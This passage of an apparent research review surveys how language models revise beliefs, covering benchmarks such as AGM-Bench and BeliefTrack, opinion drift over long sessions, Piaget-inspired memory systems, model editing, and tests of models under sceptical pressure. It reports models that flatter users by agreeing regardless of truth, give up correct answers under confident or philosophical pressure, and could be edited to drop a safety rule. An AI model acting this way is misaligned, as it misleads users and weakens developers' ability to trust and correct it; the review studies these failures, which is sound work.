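However, a model that keeps its conclusion about the library may not have made a mistake. The task is to decide what must follow if all the premises are true. In classical logic, the first two premises still imply that she will study late, whatever anyone adds. AGM theory also gives no reason to drop this conclusion, because the third premise contradicts nothing. People who change their answer are probably reading the first premise as a rule with unstated exceptions, which is a sensible way to read everyday English. Belief-R therefore measures whether models interpret conditionals as most people do, as well as whether they revise beliefs.

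*DeltaLogic* (2026) avoids some of this ambiguity by inserting, deleting or replacing one premise in existing logic problems, so that the effect on the answer is known. In its tests, small models that reasoned better from fixed premises were not always better at revising after a premise changed, and models of similar size failed in different ways.

### Beliefs that stay too long and beliefs that go too soon

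*AGM-Bench* (2026) directly tests seven models against the AGM postulates, using 2,400 artificial scenarios. The models include OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025. All seven usually accepted the new information and avoided contradicting themselves, as Success and Consistency require. But they systematically violated Inclusion, which the benchmark treats as a requirement to change as little as possible, and Preservation, a requirement to leave unrelated beliefs alone.

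The benchmark also covers the Darwiche–Pearl postulates, which apply to several revisions in a row. One covers information that becomes more specific. Someone who hears that a parcel came this week, and then that it came on Tuesday, should end up with the same beliefs as someone who heard only about Tuesday. Over a series of revisions, the models held on to information that had been withdrawn and also gave up beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. Because these mistakes are opposites, telling a model to be more open-minded or more cautious might reduce one and increase the other.

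o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which have extra training in reasoning, handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models but deteriorated faster over a series. A good score on one contradictory prompt may therefore say little about how a model will behave after ten.

The models usually accepted the new information, unlike the pupils who blamed the ammeter. But an artificial logic problem gives a model little reason to reject the premises.

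### Losing track of the evidence

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a benchmark with two kinds of puzzle, each with a short list of possible answers. In one, the model sees triples of numbers, learns whether each fits a hidden rule, and lists every rule that is still possible. In the other, it reads measurements from a faulty electrical circuit and lists every possible fault. A simple program can work out the correct list after each message, so the researchers know exactly when the model goes wrong.

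One of the circuit puzzles has two resistors, R3 and R4, in the same branch. The first measurement shows no current through R4, which leaves four possible faults: a dead battery, a switch stuck open, a break in R3 or a break in R4. The second shows no voltage across R4, which rules out a break there, because there would be a voltage across the break. The model then receives a correction saying that the second measurement was wrong and there is a voltage across R4. Now a break in R4 is the only possible fault, so the model has to bring back an option it had eliminated. In Xu and colleagues' example, the model answered that R3 was broken, although its instructions included the rule that a break in R3 would leave no voltage across R4.

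This is a failed update. A failed stay happens when new evidence leaves the correct list unchanged, but the model gives a wrong one. A failed isolation happens when the model normally gives the correct list but gives a wrong one after someone adds a remark with no evidence, such as "I am certain that the correct hypothesis is" followed by a wrong answer.

In a pilot study with 135 rule puzzles containing such remarks, Qwen3.5-Plus made errors in 46.7 per cent of cases, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 31.9 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 20.0 per cent. The main experiment used two much smaller models. These are the percentages of puzzles they failed, with the last column showing the effect of training one of them on rule puzzles:

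| Puzzle and failure | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-9B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: failed stay | 99.0 | 47.0 | 6.0 |
| Rules: failed update | 98.0 | 60.0 | 8.0 |
| Rules: failed isolation | 97.0 | 83.7 | 18.6 |
| Circuits: failed stay | 99.0 | 43.2 | 20.0 |
| Circuits: failed update | 98.0 | 62.7 | 21.4 |
| Circuits: failed isolation | 97.0 | 95.4 | 34.9 |

The model attempts each puzzle three times and fails if it makes the relevant error even once. If the attempts were independent, a 47 per cent failure rate would mean an error in about 19 per cent of attempts, and an 83.7 per cent failure rate would mean an error in about 45 per cent.

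For Qwen3.5-9B, failed isolation was the most common problem in both puzzles. Confident assertions of a wrong answer did more damage than praise or time pressure. The instructions told the model to use only the recorded evidence, although a person might reasonably give some weight to a confident colleague. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to ignore such remarks might also ignore legitimate feedback.

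Many failed stays may be errors of calculation, though they seem to be the clearest case of a model revising a belief for no reason, since the new evidence fits that belief. In one example, the model had correctly narrowed the possibilities to a single rule, then eliminated that rule because a triple didn't fit it, even though the triple wasn't supposed to fit. Models also failed more often when there were more redundant messages, perhaps partly because each message gave them another chance to make an error.

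Models without the training were also more likely to miss a correction that came long after the original mistake. When the researchers asked a model to rank all the possible answers, it often left an answer near the bottom even after a correction had made that answer possible again. This resembles the continued influence effect in the warehouse experiments, but the readers in those experiments had no other explanation to turn to, while BeliefTrack always lists the right answer.

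Detailed instructions to track the evidence and restore eliminated options had mixed effects, and for Qwen3.5-9B they raised failed updates on the rule puzzles from 60 to 69 per cent. Training worked much better. It rewarded the model for the overlap between its list and the correct one:

reward = number of answers in both lists / number of answers in either list.

If the correct list contains only a break in R4 and the model lists breaks in R3 and R4, the reward is 1/2. As the table shows, training on rule puzzles also reduced errors on circuits and made the model better at ignoring irrelevant remarks, even though the training data contained no such remarks. So the model seems to have learned something general about keeping track of evidence. It did not have to learn new concepts, because the instructions contain every possible answer.

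### Opinions that shift during a long session

*BeliefShift* (2026) distinguishes rational revision, in which new evidence changes a belief, from drift, in which a belief changes without new information. The two are easy to tell apart in a circuit puzzle but much harder to tell apart in politics.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a long task, and then asked the question again. They measured stated beliefs by having the model choose between two opposing positions. They measured behaviour by having it choose an action that implied a position, such as booking a vegan restaurant to imply support for veganism.

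In some of the tasks, two models debated a subject, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. The subjects were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. In the other tasks, the model worked alone, either reading up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure or researching the subject online. Before and after, it answered 51 questions on issues such as gun control. The readings included *The Conservative Mind* and *Development as Freedom*.

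These are the percentages of answers that changed, first for stated beliefs and then for behaviour:

| Model | Debate | Reading | Online research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
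| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

Persuasion had an even stronger effect on GPT-5, which changed 72.7 per cent of its stated beliefs when the other model relied on facts. The stated beliefs changed early in the conversation, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation got longer. The researchers chose safety requests on which the two models disagreed, so the debates don't show how easily models change their minds in general. The other model was also giving arguments, so there were reasons for these changes.

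The reading task is better evidence of drift, but its percentages include answers that would have changed anyway if the researchers had asked twice. For GPT-5's stated beliefs, there can't be many of these, because only 1.7 per cent changed after online research. The 13.5 per cent that changed after reading must therefore be mostly a real effect. Random changes would also not explain why stated beliefs moved towards the politics of the books the model had read, whether progressive or conservative. The figures for behaviour are less convincing because, for most of the models, they are similar after reading and after research, as one would expect if many of the changes were random.

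The other complication is that a political book contains reasons, and a model that changes its answers could be responding to them. Geng and colleagues tried to rule this out, using six texts and ten survey questions, by removing the sentences closest in meaning to each question. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90 per cent of its answers with or without the 200 most relevant sentences, while DeepSeek-V3.1's figure fell from about 17 to 7 per cent when they were removed. Geng and colleagues conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than what it says about the question. This may be right, but a book can give someone a reason to oppose gun control without mentioning guns, by arguing that governments should interfere less in people's lives. A reader who applied that principle to guns would be reasoning from what the book said, even if it had persuaded them too easily.

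The study shows that a model's stated opinions can depend on what it has recently read, even when nobody has asked it to reconsider them. This matters for anyone who relies on those opinions late in a long session. The change ends with the conversation unless an external memory carries something into a later one.

### Memory systems that take Piaget as their model

An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, often with an external memory. The designers of three recent memory systems say they took their rules for handling new information from Piaget, including his idea that people organise knowledge into structures called schemas.

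The system that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CAM*, describe helps a model answer questions about long documents. It cuts the text into short passages and links those that are similar in meaning or close together. For passages i and j, the strength of the connection is

s = α · (similarity in meaning) + (1 − α) · exp(−(i − j)² / 2σ²),

where i and j are their positions in the text, α sets the balance between meaning and position, and σ sets how quickly the effect of distance fades. CAM then sorts closely linked passages into groups, and a language model summarises each group. It groups and summarises the summaries in the same way, to produce a hierarchy.

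Assimilation happens whenever a new passage joins the network, where it can belong to several groups at once. Accommodation happens when the new passage's links change which group an older passage belongs to, and the language model then rewrites the affected summaries. In a detective novel, for example, early chapters about a gardener and about a missing will might fall into separate groups. If a later chapter reveals that the gardener witnessed the will, its links could bring these passages together under one new summary.

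The second system, PISA (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025), stores information in schemas. Each schema has a topic, such as drinks, and elements within it, such as coffee. When a new message arrives, PISA scores how well it matches the existing topics, then how well it matches the elements of the best-matching topic. It compares each score with a threshold, which is normally 0.70 for topics.

Suppose the memory already has a "drinks" schema that contains coffee. If the user says they like coffee in the morning, both scores are high, so PISA adds this detail to the record for coffee, which is assimilation. If the user then mentions milk, the topic matches but no element does, so PISA adds milk to the schema. If they mention a favourite song, no topic matches, so PISA creates a new schema for music. Adding milk and creating the music schema both count as accommodation.

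*To Know is to Construct* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes the third system, SCG-MEM, for long conversations. SCG-MEM files each message under keywords and keeps a list of every keyword in use. In assimilation, the language model describes a new message with keywords, and the program lets it generate only those on the list. Accommodation begins if these keywords describe the message poorly, for instance if the model assigns them very low probability. The program then lifts the restriction and adds the model's new keywords to the list.

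If the list contains "Sydney" and "July" but not "winter", the message "Sydney has winter in July" might fit the first two keywords and lead the program to add the third. The list of keywords S then changes as follows:

new S = old S ∪ {winter}.

The symbol ∪ means that everything in the old list stays.

### Whether accommodation reorganises anything

In the 1982 theory, accommodation changes a person's central concepts, whereas what PISA and SCG-MEM call accommodation mostly adds information. Adding milk doesn't change what the system has recorded about coffee, and adding "winter" leaves every other keyword unchanged. Few psychologists would call learning about a new drink conceptual change.

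Accommodation in PISA also has a different trigger, which is unfamiliarity rather than the failure of an existing concept. If the user says that they have given up coffee, the message contradicts the memory but matches both the topic and the element, so PISA assimilates it. The song contradicts nothing, yet it leads to accommodation. PISA does check the schemas it has changed for conflicts and can deactivate information as a result. Deactivating an outdated preference is belief revision, but it happens after PISA has chosen between assimilation and accommodation.

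CAM comes closest to reorganisation, because it regroups old passages and rewrites their summaries. A language model writes each summary, so it might interpret the old passages differently in a new one. But CAM regroups passages by similarity and position, not because an earlier summary failed to explain something. Li and colleagues also assume that the documents do not contradict one another, and leave contradictions to future research. CAM therefore has no way to identify anomalies.

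A harder test would require a system to move something into a different category, as students in Chi's work must do with electric current. Suppose a user mentions Sam in ten messages, and the system files Sam under friends. The user then reveals that Sam is a dog. Real accommodation would mean moving Sam to pets and reinterpreting an earlier message about Sam stealing a sandwich. If the system only added "Sam is a dog" to the entry for a friend, the language model would have to work out what that implies whenever it used the entry.

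All three systems did better than rival memory systems in their designers' tests. CAM beat the best of its rivals by an average of 3 percentage points across six sets of documents. On a collection of long conversations, PISA answered 74.8 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 72.0 per cent for the next best memory system and 74.0 per cent for a model given the whole conversation. PISA processed about a tenth as much text as that model. Zheng and colleagues report substantial gains on the same collection. But these comparisons test each design as a whole, and SCG-MEM, for instance, also differs from its rivals in how it looks up memories.

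An ablation removes one part of a system and repeats the test to see whether that part helps. When Li and colleagues removed CAM's hierarchy of summaries, its accuracy on questions about novels fell from 52.3 to 46.7 per cent. When they instead stopped passages from belonging to more than one group, it fell to 50.3 per cent. The second result supports their version of flexible assimilation, but neither ablation removes accommodation. In the main comparison with rival systems, CAM had all the text from the beginning, so it had no existing memory to accommodate to anything new. When it received the text in batches in a separate test, its accuracy stayed fairly stable. It also added new text over four times faster than systems that had to rebuild their whole memory, so the benefit of accommodation in that test was mainly speed.

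When Jia and colleagues removed the step that prepares PISA's schemas for a particular task, its accuracy on 49 medical questions fell from 84 to 69 per cent, a difference of seven questions. In another test, they prevented the system from using the structure of its memory when it looked things up, and its accuracy on 85 financial questions fell from 69 to 52 per cent. These results show that it helps to organise a memory in advance and to use that organisation, but designers could do both without drawing on Piaget's theory.

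Neither ablation removes the choice between assimilation and accommodation. In the closest test, Jia and colleagues varied the topic threshold on a single conversation. At 0.30, PISA mostly added details to existing schemas, and at 0.95 it created many more new ones. Its overall performance was best at 0.70 but remained good across the whole range, so the balance between assimilation and accommodation made little difference to the quality of its answers.

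## Should language models revise their beliefs as people do?

The rules that CAM, PISA and SCG-MEM use for handling new information come from a theory of how children learn. Justifying that choice requires a reason to think that the human way is a good one.

### Human text and a common problem

One possible reason to expect language models to revise their beliefs as people do is that they learn from text that people wrote. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues that it would be far-fetched to treat them as adequate models of the human mind, let alone of human learning, but that they may acquire some of the same representations and computations as people in particular domains.

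Text is also better evidence of what people end up believing than of how they got there. A textbook explains the tilt of the Earth's axis but leaves out Angela's nervous laugh and her second drawing. Pre-training also merges the views of many authors. According to DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, a summary of work by Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson, it includes no step in which the model reviews what it has picked up. Suppose one critic writes that a restaurant is cheap and good, another that it is cheap but bad, and a third that it is good but expensive. Two of the three say it is cheap, two say it is good, and two deny that it is both. A model that adopts the majority view on each point will contradict itself even though none of the critics did, which is not how Jill's contradictions arose.

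People and models both have to weigh new claims against what they already know, without being able to check everything. EMSNow's *Google study shows LLMs abandon correct answers under pressure* describes models that give too much weight to recent information, especially when it contradicts their first answer. Designers have a remedy that teachers lack. They can summarise the conversation, leave out who made which choice, and have the model start again from the summary.

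The strongest argument for having models revise their beliefs as people do is that models need some guard against accepting everything. In an article for the technology site Stuff (2026), researchers who had persuaded models to accept falsehoods point out that users can pressure a model unintentionally, for example by saying they are "pretty sure" a medicine works for some condition. *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) argues that a system that accepts every correction is sycophantic, not humble. This shows that models should resist some claims, but not that they should resist the same claims people do.

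Theories of how people revise their beliefs have a safer use in teaching. A tutoring program will teach Jill better if it can predict how she will respond to the news about Australia, and it can make that prediction without responding the same way itself.

### The case for stubbornness

Clemente and colleagues found that training a model on contradictory facts damaged its knowledge of unrelated ones, and they want designers to build models that resist contradictions as people do. They also suggest that people usually keep old information alongside the new and remember when each applied, rather than overwriting what they know. Someone who hears that Pluto is no longer a planet can still remember that it used to count as one.

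Clemente and colleagues are right that people resist changing their beliefs. *Beyond Evidence-Based Belief Formation*, by the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson, quotes Strike and Posner's verdict that misconceptions are "highly resistant to change", and a 2001 review by Limón which found that lessons built on contradictory evidence seldom led students to restructure their ideas. But Clemente and colleagues also credit people with great flexibility in handling contradictions, and the classroom studies found little of it. The creationist students who decided that someone had planted the fossils weren't sorting old and new information by date. Even a change with a clear date can be hard to accept. In "Pluto has been a planet my whole life!", Broughton, Sinatra and Nussbaum studied elementary pupils' emotions and attitudes about Pluto's reclassification.

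Human stubbornness protects the belief under attack, whereas the damage in GPT-2 was to facts unrelated to the contradiction. A pupil who readily gives up the distance theory of the seasons doesn't forget her friends' names. Reluctance to change her mind can't be what prevents that damage, because she wasn't reluctant. Perhaps the separate memory systems that McClelland and his colleagues proposed prevent it. Making a model refuse contradictions would therefore work around a weakness of neural networks rather than imitate a human strength.

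It may still be worth checking documents for contradictions before training, because holding one back takes much less work than repairing a damaged model. The program that Clemente and colleagues built to recognise contradictory sentences could be used for this. But it detects only disagreement, so it would flag a true correction to a mistaken model as well as a falsehood given to an accurate one, and someone would still have to find out which is which. Keeping both versions with their dates makes sense for facts that change, such as who is prime minister, but not for the distance theory, which was never true.

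### Objections to copying people

The most obvious objection is that people often revise their beliefs in ways that protect errors. One of Ohlsson's examples is the psychologist Gordon Allport's theory that frequent contact with members of an ethnic group would weaken negative stereotypes by supplying evidence against them. Its predictions failed, and researchers had to reformulate it. Nobody would want a model to keep a stereotype just to resemble people. Gershman's Bayesian defence of resistance to revision does not answer this objection, because it gives designers no reason to copy people's initial beliefs.

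Another objection is that models have no evident counterpart to dissatisfaction, which in the 1982 theory includes a wish to reduce inconsistencies among one's beliefs. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, explain why training might not produce one. A model learns to predict a fixed body of text, and then to give answers that match a fixed set of human ratings. Neither task requires it to take in new information about a changing world. But Hase and colleagues also cite work in which models sometimes learned during fine-tuning to rely more on sources that had proved informative. A designer also doesn't need a feeling of dissatisfaction, only something that serves the same function. The training in BeliefTrack, for instance, made a model much better at following the evidence. The lack of a motive therefore counts much more against using the theory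 to predict what ordinary models do than against using it to design new ones.

Training raises a different difficulty because it changes a model's weights whether or not the claim has been judged plausible. Ars Technica's *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* (2026) describes what researchers call negation neglect, in which models absorbed false statements from their training data even when the documents repeatedly warned, in varied wording, that the statements were false. The article contrasts the models with an eight-year-old who hears a lie and is immediately told that it was a joke. Adults can keep relying on a claim after it is corrected, as the readers of the warehouse story did when they remembered that the closet had been empty and still blamed the paint. But they did remember the correction, and a person who reads a warning first can read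 the rest sceptically.

Slocum and colleagues found that claims took hold more easily when the model already gave them a higher probability. A defender of plausibility could cite this finding, but the prior probability affects only how far training succeeds, and training includes no step at which the model can reject a claim. Designers who want plausibility judged before learning will have to add that check to the process that selects the documents.

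A filter that used this judgement to reject implausible claims would also reject true surprises, such as the fact that the Earth is nearest the Sun in January. If Muller's estimate is right, a filter that dismissed every claim of a great discovery would be highly accurate but would miss every real one. Filtering by plausibility would also let through any falsehood that sounded reasonable. In Sun and colleagues' memory task, plausible contradictions did more harm than absurd ones.

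*Truth for Believable AI* gives a rule that avoids part of this problem. The system stores each belief with a confidence between 0 and 1, and accepts a correction if

confidence in the stored belief < 0.75, or a separate store of documents supports the correction.

Suppose the system is 0.9 confident that Sydney is warm in July. Under the rule, a user who disagrees will change its answer only if the claim matches a source in the document store, such as an almanac. The system can therefore correct a confident mistake, but only if the store contains the right information. If its confidence is only 0.6, it accepts any correction, even a false one, so its answer depends on the most recent correction.

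The best defense of plausibility is that its theorists never meant it as a test for acceptance. For Rescher, and for Lombardi and colleagues, a person can find a claim plausible without believing it. A plausible claim that contradicts an existing belief would then be a reason to look further, and an implausible one might also deserve a check if a mistake would have serious consequences.

### Logic and probability as rival standards

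Anyone who rejects the human standard needs another, and the AGM postulates are one candidate. By these postulates, the models tested in AGM-Bench were good at accepting new claims but bad at leaving their other beliefs unchanged. However, the basic postulates don't cover degrees of confidence, and the Success postulate would require a model to believe whatever any user tells it.

Hase and colleagues prefer Bayesian reasoning, which they call the gold standard. The usual argument for it is that people whose degrees of belief follow the rules of probability can systematically do better than others at bets on future events. Their subject is model editing, which means changing a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about some fact, as ROME and MEMIT do. They list twelve open problems, and several of them make it hard to say what even a perfect Bayesian should believe after an edit:

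- **Background beliefs.** Imagine that every raven seen so far is black and only one object in the world remains unseen. If it turns out to be a green apple, all ravens are black. If billions of objects remain unseen, one green apple tells us almost nothing. To judge whether a model drew the right conclusion, we would have to know what else it believes.
- **Many possible worlds.** An edit that makes Obama and Trudeau compatriots doesn't settle whether both are American, both Canadian or neither.
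- **Unknown consequences.** If the Moon were made of cheese, did the Apollo astronauts bring back cheese and call it rock? Nobody can write the answer key for so large a change, although it would be the hardest test of an editing method.
- **Disputed probabilities.** Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change how likely we think it is to be venomous, but experts may disagree about how much.
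- **Cost.** An agent that spent all its time making its beliefs consistent would never do anything else.

To get round these problems, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which the right answers are known. They generated sentences about real people and places, with rules linking one property to another, so that where someone studied affects their likely occupation. They trained a small model with 83 million weights on this text, then edited single facts and compared its probabilities with those of a Bayesian program that had counted the same sentences. The program works out the chance of a job from

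P(job) = Σ P(job | school) · P(school),

adding up over all the schools the person might have attended. For example, suppose that 70 per cent of one school's graduates are politicians, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else's. If the program's confidence that a woman went to that school rises from 0.05 to 0.98, the chance that she is a politician should rise from about 8 to 69 per cent.

The edited model always gave the new fact when asked for it directly. But when the edit should have changed the answer to a related question, the model gave the right answer only 1 per cent of the time. In one case, after an edit changed the university Grace Stone Coates had attended, the model still gave her old occupation and did not even treat a sentence stating that the new claim about her university was true as true. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation already failed to add up properly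 before any editing, so the edits did not cause all of the inconsistency. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better, and Slocum and colleagues later got much wider effects from training on thousands of varied documents. For short edits, however, *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found a success rate of 38.5 per cent for methods that earlier studies had credited with 96.8 per cent. The earlier figure was higher largely because those tests had leaked the content and length of the correct answer.

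*Are language models rational?* (2024) raises two doubts about whether these norms apply to models at all. Models learn from text that is not coherent as a whole, so it is unclear why we should require them to be coherent. And the probabilities they compute belong to strings of words and don't measure how strongly a model believes a proposition. Hase and colleagues illustrate the second point with the title of a Beyoncé album. A model could express 80 per cent confidence by giving the title a probability of 0.8, or by being certain to write the title followed by "I am 80% sure of it". An edit that changes one may not change the other. Hase and colleagues add that a model may have no single set of beliefs to edit, if it works more like a simulator of many authors or a database that people fill.

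These doubts are weaker than they were in 2024. Smolin and Wilder showed that one hidden degree of belief predicts many of a capable model's answers and decisions, so the Bayesian standard has something to apply to. A user with a medical question also has good reason to want consistent answers, even if the incoherence of the training text explains why models contradict themselves. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) goes further and argues that each proposition should have a stable identity in every wording and language, with a degree of confidence that obeys the laws of probability. DebateLab@KIT describes a less drastic remedy, in which a model writes down its beliefs and what follows from them, then trains on the result. This removed many inconsistencies, though not all, and helped a newly learned belief affect related ones, which the edits in the artificial world failed to do.

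Consistency is a limited standard because a consistent set of beliefs can be false. A model could consistently apply the theory that seasons depend on Earth's distance from the sun, even saying that Australia and Europe have winter at the same time, and be less accurate than a model that contradicted itself but was right about the seasons half the time.

### Usefulness instead of truth

Ohlsson thinks that norms like these have also misled research on people. In his account, psychologists choose a theory of how the mind ought to work, observe that people depart from it, and spend years explaining the departures. He compares them with ancient astronomers who assumed that planets ought to move in circles and spent two thousand years explaining why they didn't appear to. Researchers who study conceptual change assume that people base beliefs on evidence, hold them as firmly as the evidence warrants,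 and revise them when it changes. If people don't work that way, their failure to revise needs no special explanation.

What guides them instead, he suggests, is how useful an idea has been. He borrows the mathematics from ACT-R, a computer model of the mind by the psychologist John Anderson. Each idea has a utility u, and the chance that a person will use it is its share of the total utility of the ideas that apply. After each use, the utility moves towards the reward R:

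new u = old u + α · (R − old u),

where α sets the speed of learning. Suppose an old idea has a utility of 0.8 and a new one has 0.2, with α at 0.2 and a reward of 1 for each success. At first the person will use the new idea only one time in five. If the old idea's utility stays where it is, the new one needs seven successes to overtake it. An idea that started at zero would never get a chance, which might explain why a student can hear the right explanation and go on as before.

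In this account, unlike the 1982 theory, people change their beliefs because the new idea succeeds, and they don't have to be dissatisfied with the old one. The old idea also survives because it remains useful, as a flat Earth does for making maps, and this fits the evidence for coexistence. But Ohlsson's claim that people don't base general beliefs on evidence rests mainly on what he calls informal observations, such as the number of people who have firm opinions on austerity and no data. Refutation texts also change people's answers before those people have done anything useful with the new idea. A defender of Ohlsson's theory would have to say that people first accept the text on trust and that usefulness decides what lasts.

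Ohlsson answers two other objections. The first is that evolution should have favoured true beliefs. He replies that it could only favour successful behaviour, and that someone who thinks lightning is the anger of the gods will still take shelter. The second is that scientists do revise their theories in response to evidence. He attributes this to their years of training and to institutions that demand it. If he is right, people learn the best way to revise beliefs, often against their inclinations, and developers who want to imitate it should study how scientists check one another's work before they study how pupils protect their ideas.

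Ohlsson's idea of utility may describe some models rather well. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) cites research in which models trained on human ratings tended to agree with users whether or not the users were right, probably because the raters had preferred agreeable answers. In Ohlsson's terms, agreeing had been useful. The example also shows why usefulness alone is a poor standard to recommend. What counts as useful depends on what is rewarded, and a designer who chooses rewards that track the truth has gone back to a norm of truth.

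### Beliefs that should be hard to shake

Both Bayesians and researchers who study human learning expect some beliefs to be much harder to change than others. The philosopher W. V. Quine pictured knowledge as a web, with everyday observations at the edge and logic, mathematics and basic science near the centre. He thought that any belief could change, but that a change near the centre would affect many others. Ludwig Wittgenstein held that some certainties, such as "I have hands", are like hinges on which inquiry turns, and that we don't base them on evidence.

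Sokol and colleagues use these ideas to distinguish how certain a belief is from how central it is. I may be certain of what I had for breakfast even though almost nothing else depends on it. The belief that 2 + 2 = 4 is much more central, because all counting and measurement would be in doubt if it were false.

An early test of whether models treat central beliefs differently from others had mixed results. Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, presented models with 1,709 observations that contradicted general facts, such as a shark living in a freshwater lake. When asked for the best explanation, the GPT models chose one that protected the general fact about 80 per cent of the time. When asked which statement to revise, models mostly gave up the fact. The largest Flan-T5 model protected it in 83 per cent of cases on the first task and 7 per cent on the second. The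 wording of the revision task may explain some of this difference. A model could protect the fact only by choosing to revise a negative statement, such as "there is no misidentification in the observation", while the observation contradicted the fact directly. A model that picked whichever statement was contradicted would therefore almost never protect the fact.

Sokol and colleagues applied pressure in conversation instead. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 on five claims, including that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round and that the Moon landings happened. They appealed to friendship and trust, and raised general doubts about whether a language model can know anything, but gave no evidence about the claims. All the earlier models eventually endorsed the false statement or suspended judgement. Some of the later ones, which included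 Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, withstood the personal appeals but gave way to the philosophical doubts.

The test is strict because the researchers ran each conversation five times per model and claim, and marked a turn as a failure if the model gave way there in any run. Each conversation had 20 turns, so a model that gave way at random on 1 per cent of turns would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure across the 100 turns. The results show whether failures happened but not how often, and the test included no unimportant beliefs for comparison, so the models may still protect central beliefs better than others. Some models may also have been playing along without saying so.

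The models kept asserting that 2 + 2 = 4 as long as they could answer the sceptic, and abandoned the claim when they couldn't. None kept the claim while admitting that it had no answer. Doing so would have been sensible, since a general doubt about how a model knows things is no reason to single out arithmetic. Sokol and colleagues expect that people would do this more often, but they did not test any people.

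Whether models should have such fixed points depends on what those points resist. People can use excuses and rationalisation to hold on to core beliefs, even false ones, against good evidence as well as bad arguments. Sokol and colleagues ask only that models resist pressure that brings no evidence against the particular claim. A model could do this and still give up a central belief when a measurement contradicted it, which is a better policy than the human one. This policy also avoids a conflict with developers, who need to be able to correct a model's most basic mistakes, as Hase and colleagues point out.

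### Policies that depend on the task and the source

Much of the disagreement comes from looking for one rule for every task. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Sydney is hot in July". A model that is proofreading should leave it unchanged, one that is helping with a fantasy novel should accept it, and one that is planning a holiday should object. Sun and colleagues also concluded from their experiments that how much a model should rely on a passage depends on the task.

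Whether a model should revise a belief also depends on the source of the new claim. Hase and colleagues complain that a typical edit only states a claim, such as that the Space Needle is in London, without indicating who says so or why. A developer correcting an error and a stranger trying to remove a safety rule may both want to change the same weights, but the model should yield only to the developer. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) proposes writing down principles for such cases, including how a system should weigh evidence and when it should consider the source, so that people can inspect and dispute them.

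A critic could say that this only moves the problem, because the model now has to recognise the task and decide whom to trust. Strangers can claim to be developers, and Hase and colleagues mention evidence that models often use poor signs of trustworthiness when they read documents. One can reply that people have the same difficulty, and that a written rule at least makes it possible to see where a mistake came from. A program can also record the source of text in a prompt or an external memory and keep it attached to the claim. Models do not reliably respect such labels in training, as the research on negation neglect shows, where they ignored warnings. The people who choose the training documents therefore have to decide what to trust before training starts.
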